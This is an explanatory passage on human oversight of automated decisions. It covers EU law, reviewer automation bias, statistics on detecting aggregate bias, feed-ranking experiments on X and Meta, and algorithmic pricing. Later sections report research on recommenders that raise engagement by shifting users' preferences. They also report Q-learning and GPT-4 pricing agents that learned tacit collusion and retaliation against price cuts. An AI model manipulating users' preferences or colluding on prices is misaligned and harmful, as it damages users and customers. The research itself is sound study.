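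Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and is partly caused by how that organisation works. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know the right decision to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, and for many decisions nobody does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly notes that an inspector can compare a system's documentation or accuracy with a fixed standard, but has no obvious standard for effective oversight.

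### What a reviewer needs

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a detailed account of good and bad review. The paper adopts four conditions from earlier research: a reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to disagree with it, and a real intention to protect the people it affects.

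Reviewers often lack at least one of these. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, managers cared more about the number of debt notices than their accuracy. Many employees sent the notices without properly reviewing them.

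The EDPS's follow-up, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), recommends that reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during reviews, and the authority to pause the whole system without fear of punishment. It also says that if a system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before using it.

The checklist also recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is better evidence of how well they review than how often they agree with the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Careful officers would produce that figure if the tool was right 95% of the time, but so would officers who overruled one recommendation in 20 at random. If a supervisor planted 40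 wrong recommendations in a test and the officers rejected ten, the supervisor would know that they catch about a quarter of such errors. Airports also add images of weapons to X-ray scans and tell screeners which ones they missed.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's rules on app-based work are more demanding than Article 14. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise people's work through automated systems, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies. It covers software that makes or supports decisions on matters such as assignments and pay, so a company can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer, as it often can with Article 22 of the GDPR.

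Platforms must employ enough trained people to oversee these systems. The overseers must have the authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing their job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision that significantly affects them, and they can request a review. The platform must answer a review request within two weeks.

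The most important duty for aggregate effects is an evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. It must cover how automated decisions affect workers, including whether they receive equal treatment. Nobody can judge equal treatment from a single case, so a serious evaluation has to compare groups, even though a platform might read the Directive's phrase "the impact of individual decisions" as permission to examine cases one at a time. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may include changing or abandoning the system.

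Comparing groups may be difficult because the Directive forbids platforms from using these systems to infer workers' ethnicity, health or religion. An evaluator might have to ask workers to volunteer this information. Two years is also a long time between evaluations when an optimiser's settings can change every few weeks, as X's ranking weights did in 2026. The Directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to inform workers before introducing changes that affect working conditions, and to consult workers' representatives about substantial changes. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must pay the reasonable cost of an expert to help the representatives.

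Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline and the other 23 missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds that about ten others had finished their consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the Directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only three states, without Lithuania. It estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

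The European Commission responded by urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. In most of the EU, drivers therefore can't yet take a platform to court for failing to carry out the two-yearly evaluation.

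### Whether reviewers catch errors

Ben Green argues that better design can't fix human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he says that people mostly can't do the checking, and that requiring a reviewer makes flawed software look acceptable, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected.

Green's second argument could be right even if reviewers were fairly good at their job. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and reviewers catch 600 of those refusals. The other 400 people still don't get their benefits. If the promise of review persuaded the government to buy the software, review has made things worse, unless staff working without the software would have made at least 400 such mistakes.

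The EDPS agrees with much of this, although it thinks good review is possible. It warns that relying on a person as the last safeguard can legitimise a defective system, and it also wants institutional checks, such as public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use. It cautions against making the reviewer a scapegoat when the fault lies in the design or the workload. This is a problem for the argument from responsibility, because blame may fall most easily on the person who had the least control.

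Experiments on automation bias mostly support Green's first argument. In one from 2023, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced got 82% and 46% right, so expertise reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

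Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch the software's mistakes. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A 2023 study found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain by being right. The effect seems to depend on whether the explanation makes a mistake easier to spot or just makes the software sound convincing.

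In a 2025 study, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that feature, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

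None of these experiments tested someone supervising a backend optimiser. That job is probably harder in one respect, because a mammogram usually contains the evidence that the software has made a mistake, whereas a reviewer can't tell from one parcel's delivery slot how often the rest of the district gets the late slot.

### Why reading cases misses a small gap

Even a reviewer who never tires and isn't influenced by the software would have this problem. Suppose a system accepts 50% of applicants from group A and 48% from an equally qualified group B, and every decision looks reasonable on its own. A standard formula gives the number of cases from each group that someone would need in order to detect the gap:

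n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it really exists. Putting in the numbers gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

The reviewer would need about 9,800 cases from each group, or 19,600 altogether. The gap appears squared at the bottom of the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

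| Acceptance rates | Cases needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

If the reviewer reads 200 files, 100 from each group, on average 50 people from group A and 48 from group B will have succeeded, but chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about seven. In roughly four out of ten such samples, group B would do at least as well as group A. A statistical test on the 200 files would find a significant difference about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected if there were no gap at all. With so few files, the reviewer could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points or more, such as 50% against 31%.

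Reading all 19,600 files at five minutes each would take one person about 1,630 hours, most of a working year. It would also be unnecessary, because the calculation uses only each applicant's group and result, which a computer can count in seconds. Reading files is useful afterwards, to work out why the gap exists. It is also a good way to find mistakes that are obvious in a single file. If 5% of the files contained such a mistake, a sample of 200 would include about ten of them.

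The EDPS checklist suggests reviewing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%. Whether that is enough depends on how many decisions there are. For a system that makes 200,000 decisions a year, 10% is 20,000 files, which is just enough to detect the two-point gap if the groups are the same size. For a system that makes 5,000, it is 500 files, and the gap would have to be about 12 points to be detected. If ten reviewers split the 20,000 files evenly, they won't detect the two-point gap unless someone combines their results.

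Large optimisers have plenty of data. If a ride-hailing app decides 100,000 times a day whether to offer a trip to a particular driver, it makes 19,600 decisions in under five hours. The platform would need more than that for a reliable answer, because the formula assumes independent cases, and many of these decisions concern the same drivers. But it could still get a reliable answer quickly if it knew which group each driver belonged to.

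### Millions of choices an hour

Suppose a system makes a million choices an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take almost 2,800 people working without breaks, and checking a 10% sample would take about 280. Companies are unlikely to pay for either, and the reviews would be poor anyway because ten seconds is too short to judge whether a complicated choice is wrong.

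The EDPS accepts that people can check only a sample when there are this many decisions. It acknowledges that the outputs have usually taken effect by the time someone reads them, and that sampling doesn't protect people whose cases aren't in the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software is uncertain. That helps with unusual cases, but it can miss a harmful pattern made up of a million small choices, because an optimiser can be completely certain about each one.

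A stop button has a similar weakness, because somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. If pricing software makes a million sales an hour and overcharges by 30p each time, customers will have been overcharged £150,000 by the time a supervisor notices half an hour later. Stopping can also do damage. A delivery firm that switches off its routing software at three in the morning has no plan for the day unless it has kept an older one.

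The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She concluded that people can't check a computer's individual decisions in real time and can only judge at a more general level whether the results are acceptable.

### Approving the objective instead of the output

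Bainbridge's conclusion suggests a more practical job for the reviewer. Nobody can read every feed, but a person could review the four changes X made to one of its ranking weights between August and December 2026. Each change affects every feed on the service, so a decision about a weight matters far more than a decision about one post. Similarly, a manager at a delivery firm could approve the objective of minimising driving time, provided that no district gets the late slot more than 52% of the time in any month. The software would have to plan within that limit, without the manager having to look at individual parcels.

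EU law leans slightly in this direction. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, notes that recital 73 of the AI Act calls for built-in constraints that a system can't override, but only "where appropriate". The table compares what the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive require at each level.

| What a person could check | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
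| Each output before it takes effect | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Only for suspensions, account closures and similarly harmful decisions |
| The objective | The provider must document it | The platform must disclose the main factors and their relative importance |
| The limits | Built-in constraints where appropriate | Fixed bans on some uses of data and on putting workers under undue pressure |
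| Changes | A new assessment after a substantial modification | Notice in advance, and consultation on substantial changes |
| The pattern of results | The provider must monitor performance after release | An evaluation at least every two years |

Neither law generally requires an independent person to approve the objective. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. Under the Directive, workers' representatives can object to a platform's plans but can't veto them. Neither law covers the feeds, shop prices and parcel routes that prompted the debate, except that the Directive protects couriers who work through an app.

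A reviewer who approves a system's objectives also needs results from a trial because, as Narayanan said of Twitter's code, the weights alone don't reveal what a ranking will do. The trial has to be large enough to show the effect, and somebody has to decide in advance which groups and outcomes to measure. For example, a limit on late deliveries by district wouldn't protect disabled customers who are spread evenly across the city.

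The reviewer may also face the same pressures as someone reviewing individual decisions. If professionals put their company's interests first when they decide on one loan, they may well do the same when they approve a pricing objective worth millions. The experiments on automation bias tested people who judged individual cases, so there is little direct evidence on whether reviewers would do better with objectives and trial results. They would at least have information that can show an aggregate effect.

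## How much feed ranking changes opinions and behaviour

A reviewer who approves a ranking system needs to know what it does to the people who use it, and researchers have been testing this on real social networks since 2020. In most of these experiments, they randomly assign some users a different feed, then compare the two groups' behaviour and survey answers. Ranking clearly changes what people see and how long they stay. Its effect on opinions is smaller, and several large experiments didn't find one.

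### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, views on the issues or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

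Other experiments in the project had similar results. One, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Another removed reshared posts, which reduced the amount of political news people saw but didn't detectably change their opinions.

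These results have several possible explanations besides ranking having no effect. Three months may be too short for an effect to appear, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends passed on. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may also affect what people write. If activists write angrier posts because anger spreads, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, and comparing the two groups won't reveal this effect.

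In that study, Twitter users reported how they felt after each tweet. Tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking left them feeling worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological timeline did. But a reaction to one tweet may fade within minutes, so the finding doesn't establish a lasting change in attitudes.

### The emergency changes of 2020

Facebook's ranked feed differed from its usual form during the Meta experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

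The emergency changes could explain much of the difference in what the two groups saw. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in an equally long chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's count by 24% to 59, the usual ranked feed would have had about 78, a difference of 22% instead of 41%. This is a rough calculation, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly.

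Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to news, so they haven't shown that the usual feed changes attitudes. But their finding limits what we can conclude from the original experiment, which compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. The usual ranked feed might have done worse in that comparison.

Meta says it was open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Wagner had earlier praised the studies as rigorous but warned that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta funded the 2023 study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works. Meta says it had no right to approve the results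 before publication.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The experiment on X mentioned earlier avoided some of these problems because X had no part in it. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so researchers could pay people to use one or the other. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people.

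Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effects of both switching ranking on and switching it off, in each case comparing people who switched with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Ranking stayed off | Ranking switched on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
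| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 points* |
| Republican-leaning policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points* |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 points* |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points* |

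*Not statistically significant. Some differences don't match the percentages exactly because of rounding.

Switching ranking on made people's views on several issues more conservative. For every 1,000 people who switched it on, about 55 more considered the Trump investigations unacceptable than would have otherwise. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

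Switching ranking off had no measurable effect on any of these attitudes. A small sample is an unlikely explanation, since this part of the experiment had three times as many people. If switching ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by 0.12, but it rose by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Seven weeks of ranking changed people's opinions about matters in the news, but neither switch changed which party they identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

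### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to accounts they don't follow yet, and they follow some of them. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so users still see posts from these accounts after switching ranking off.

The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed. Posts from political activists made up 21.5% of the chronological feed and 27.3% of the ranked one, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, a bigger increase than for liberal posts.

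The researchers also recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists, with no comparable change for liberal activists. By the end, their chronological feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had left ranking off. Because the chronological feed isn't ranked, this is good evidence that ranking had changed whom they followed.

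Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed to begin with. X used the ranked feed by default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it, and people who make that choice may react differently to what they see. They were also slightly older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for differences like these didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality. Future studies could settle this by randomly assigning new users their first feed.

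If the researchers are right, the Meta results are easier to understand. Many participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years before the experiment, and three months without one wouldn't have removed the pages and groups they had already joined. Deactivating an account does remove them, at least temporarily, and an earlier experiment found that people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

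This also means that switching off an optimiser may not undo its effects. The experiment suggests that an overseer would be wrong to conclude that X's ranking had never had any influence just because opinions didn't change after it was switched off.

### How far the X result goes

About a fifth of the people who completed the first survey didn't complete the second. Dropout was almost identical for the two assigned feeds. It was slightly higher among people who had to change feed than among those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that dropout doesn't explain the results. For most participants, the researchers also had to rely on self-reports of whether they had used the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time, and data from the browser extension showed a similar rate among the people who installed it.

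The timing and the platform are more serious limits. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking many times since. The participants used X at least several times a month, so the effect is probably smaller for occasional users. Nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over several years.

It is also unclear why the ranking favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the political effect may be a by-product of promoting whatever gets attention, which in this case was conservative content. In another country the same objective might favour the left. If he is right, the effect is unintended and falls outside the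 EU AI Act's election clause.

### Re-ranking feeds from outside

The X experiment compared two feeds that differed in many ways. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a new title) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 Americans, and a language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others. It left the control groups' feeds in their original order.

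The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties, but an attitude that changes in a week might change back just as quickly. Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

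In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but much longer test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. For example, one ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added reliable news.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The difference between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and one of those was a small fall in positive experiences on the platforms. The effect on polarisation is so small that it would be unwise to rely on it until it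 has been replicated.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write different posts. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which may have reduced the measured effect. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested them.

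These two experiments show that a change in ranking can affect hostility between parties, though they don't show that X's or Facebook's own ranking increases it. They also suggest that a platform can reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. In the longer experiment, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

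### How a system can gain by changing its users

So far, any change in users' opinions could be a side effect of showing them engaging posts. Some AI researchers also worry that a recommender system could score better on its objective by changing what its users want.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider software that tries to predict what people will click. It can improve by making better predictions or by making people more predictable. They call the second possibility auto-induced distributional shift, meaning the software's behaviour changes the data it later receives. They also distinguish the existence of an incentive from a system learning to act on it. If training rewards only the next click, the system may never discover that changing users improves later results.

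Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, express the incentive mathematically. Write a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the qualities of the post the user chooses as another list, xₜ. The engagement is the two lists multiplied together item by item and added up:

engagement at time t = uₜ · xₜ

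A short-sighted system tries to maximise this amount for the next post only. A long-term system tries to maximise the expected total:

u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + … + u_T · x_T

What the system shows can change a user's preferences, so u₂ depends partly on the posts shown at time 1. The long-term system can therefore increase the total by matching posts to the user's current tastes or by shifting those tastes towards more engaging posts.

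Suppose a user's interest in gardening stays at 0.6. Her interest in politics starts at 0.4, but every political post she sees raises it by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Each system shows her ten posts.

| System | What it shows | Engagement, posts 1–3 | Engagement, posts 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Gardening every time | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Long-term | Politics every time | 1.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

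The long-term system does worse at first but gets a higher total because it has turned a gardener into someone who follows politics. Its objective contains no reference to politics and no instruction to change her.

Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated users. The long-term system scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the researchers judged the chosen posts by the users' original tastes, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less strongly. Adding a penalty for these shifts raised the long-term system's score on original tastes to 6.21 but lowered its engagement score to 5.28.

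One proposal is for companies to use past data to predict how a new recommendation system would shift users' tastes before they launch it. A company would then compare the predicted shifts with those expected from a reference, such as random recommendations, and investigate any large difference. A reviewer could use this comparison alongside the results of a trial. But the comparison depends on an accurate model of how people's tastes develop, which is much harder to build for real users than for simulated ones.

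Krueger and colleagues show that approving a recommender's objective may not be enough, because the training method can also affect how much the system changes users' interests. In their simulated news service, reading about a topic always made users more interested in it, and users who disliked the articles came back less often. The researchers trained one set of recommenders in the ordinary way and another with a method that repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Both sets were trained to predict clicks accurately, but the second changed users' interests faster and further.

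Something similar could happen at a real company even if its ranking software optimizes only for the next click. If engineers try several versions for a month and keep whichever brings people back most often, they may unintentionally select the version that changes users the most.

### What experiments on real platforms have not shown

Both sets of simulations assume that recommendations change people's preferences, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a system would benefit from changing them. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with people in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation, but the experiment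 was not run on a real social network.

The X experiment supports part of the theory. Ranking led people to use X more and changed whom they followed, which changed the data the software would later learn from. This is close to what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift.

This evidence doesn't show that X's software had learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. A system that optimises only for immediate engagement could produce the same results by accident if it promotes popular activists. To distinguish the two explanations, a company could randomly assign users to a ranking system trained for immediate engagement or one trained for long-term engagement, then measure their interests months later. Outsiders can't run that experiment with a browser extension, because they don't control how the platform trains its software. None of the experiments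 described here made this comparison.

### What someone reading the posts would have noticed

In the summer of 2023, about 17 in every 100 posts in X's ranked feed were conservative, compared with 15 in the chronological feed. An overseer reading either feed would have seen ordinary posts that people had chosen to publish, such as a joke or an activist's complaint about immigration. By the formula in the previous section, the overseer would have needed to read about 3,300 posts from each feed to detect the difference reliably, and probably more, because posts in the same person's feed tend to be alike.

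The lack of news would have been much easier to spot. The share of posts from news organisations differed so much between the feeds that reading about 100 posts from each would have been enough to notice it. But an overseer who read only the ranked feed wouldn't have known how much news to expect. Neither comparison would have revealed that anyone's opinions had changed. The researchers discovered that by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them.

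Reading individual posts works better for the hostile content that Piccardi and colleagues studied. A language model or a person could recognise it one post at a time, and it made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds. An overseer could have flagged these posts, but reading them wouldn't have shown that moving them down the feed would make people about two degrees warmer towards their opponents. The participants didn't notice much either. Across all the groups, including those whose feeds stayed the same, 74% said the extension had made no difference to their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

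## How pricing software can raise prices without an agreement

Customers can see prices, which are already numbers, whereas researchers need surveys to find out whether a feed has changed anyone's opinions. But a customer who pays £5 can't tell whether the shop would have charged less if it had faced tougher competition.

A price above the level that independent competition would produce is called a supracompetitive price. Sellers have usually needed some kind of understanding to sustain one, and cartels tend to leave evidence such as meetings and messages. Pricing software might get sellers to the same result without any contact between them, and without anyone at either company intending it. (Personalised pricing is a separate practice.)

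### Why two sellers might keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's sales depend on both prices:

sales = 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price

A shop that raises its price by £1 loses two sales, and its rival gains one. If each shop sets whatever price earns it the most given the other's price, both end up at £3.33. If they set their prices jointly, they choose £5.

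| What happens | Price at shop A | Price at shop B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | £3.33 | £3.33 | £22.22 | £22.22 |
| Both charge the joint price | £5.00 | £5.00 | £25.00 | £25.00 |
| A undercuts B | £3.75 | £5.00 | £28.13 | £18.75 |

The joint price costs customers £19.44, far more than the £5.56 the shops gain between them. Customers lose this amount because they pay £1.67 extra on each of the ten units they still buy and go without another 3.33 units.

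If the shops set prices only once, the joint price won't hold, because either shop could earn £28.13 by undercutting the other. It can hold if they set prices again and again. Suppose each shop charges £5 until the other undercuts it, then charges £3.33 for ever. Undercutting now gains a shop £3.13 once and costs it £2.78 in every later period. If the shop values next period's profit at a fraction d of today's, staying at £5 is worthwhile when:

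25 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 28.13 + 22.22 × d ÷ (1 − d)

The left side is the value of earning £25 in every period, and the right side is the value of undercutting once and competing from then on. The condition holds if d is at least 0.53.

The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. If d is 0.95, the shop that undercut loses £5.15 over two periods at £3.33, which is more than it gained.

Software that changes prices every day meets this condition easily, because tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's. Two sellers who never discuss prices will find it much harder to reach £5 and to respond to price cuts in a way that deters further cuts.

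### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could do this by trial and error. They simulated a market with two sellers, each of which had 15 prices to choose from. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores. Each table had a score for every price the program could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous period, or 3,375 scores in all. After each period, the program updated one of them:

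new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit now + d × best score available next period)

Here a controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and d was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest scores. They had no information about how the market worked, no instructions to cooperate, and no way to communicate.

The two shops show how such a table can come to favour high prices. If d is 0.95, charging £5 for ever is worth £500. If every price cut leads to two periods at £3.33 before prices recover, cutting the price is worth about £498. A program with accurate scores would therefore stay at £5, even though its code contains no rule about retaliation.

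Calvano and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and measured profits on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (a monopolist controlling both sellers). Average profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings.

High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. The programs never responded to a cut by keeping prices low permanently, probably because their own random experiments would have set off an endless price war. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, or made them value only immediate profit, profits stayed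 fairly close to the competitive level.

The effect weakened with more sellers but didn't disappear. In the main experiment, profits reached 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, people rarely kept prices high with three sellers and almost never with four, although some later experiments found more coordination.

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that this would happen in a real market. With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years, and demand, costs and competitors would change in the meantime. The simulated market was also very simple. When a competitor entered and left at random, profits fell below 60% and many price cuts became worthwhile.

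The long learning time is a weaker objection than it seems, because prices began to rise well before the programs settled, and programs that had already learned against one opponent adapted to a new one in less than a tenth of the original time. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) also cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which several kinds of program reached high prices much sooner when they started with strategies learned in advance.

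### Language models as price setters

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, because its general training already covers a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4 in the same kind of market for only 300 periods. Each of the two sellers had its own agent, a copy of GPT-4 that set its prices. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or say that the competitor was also a machine.

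The study used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version included the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged the agent to experiment and included the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

In this market, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Agents given the instructions that mentioned lower prices charged 1.69 on average. Agents given the instructions about profitability charged considerably more, sometimes above 1.92, and earned close to the monopoly profit. A manager who read either set of instructions would probably have approved it, since both look like ordinary business advice.

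Concern about price wars may be one reason for the high prices. Agents given the instructions about profitability wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, although few notes from either group mentioned price wars at all. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, while a plan to undercut the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars seems to be only part of the explanation.

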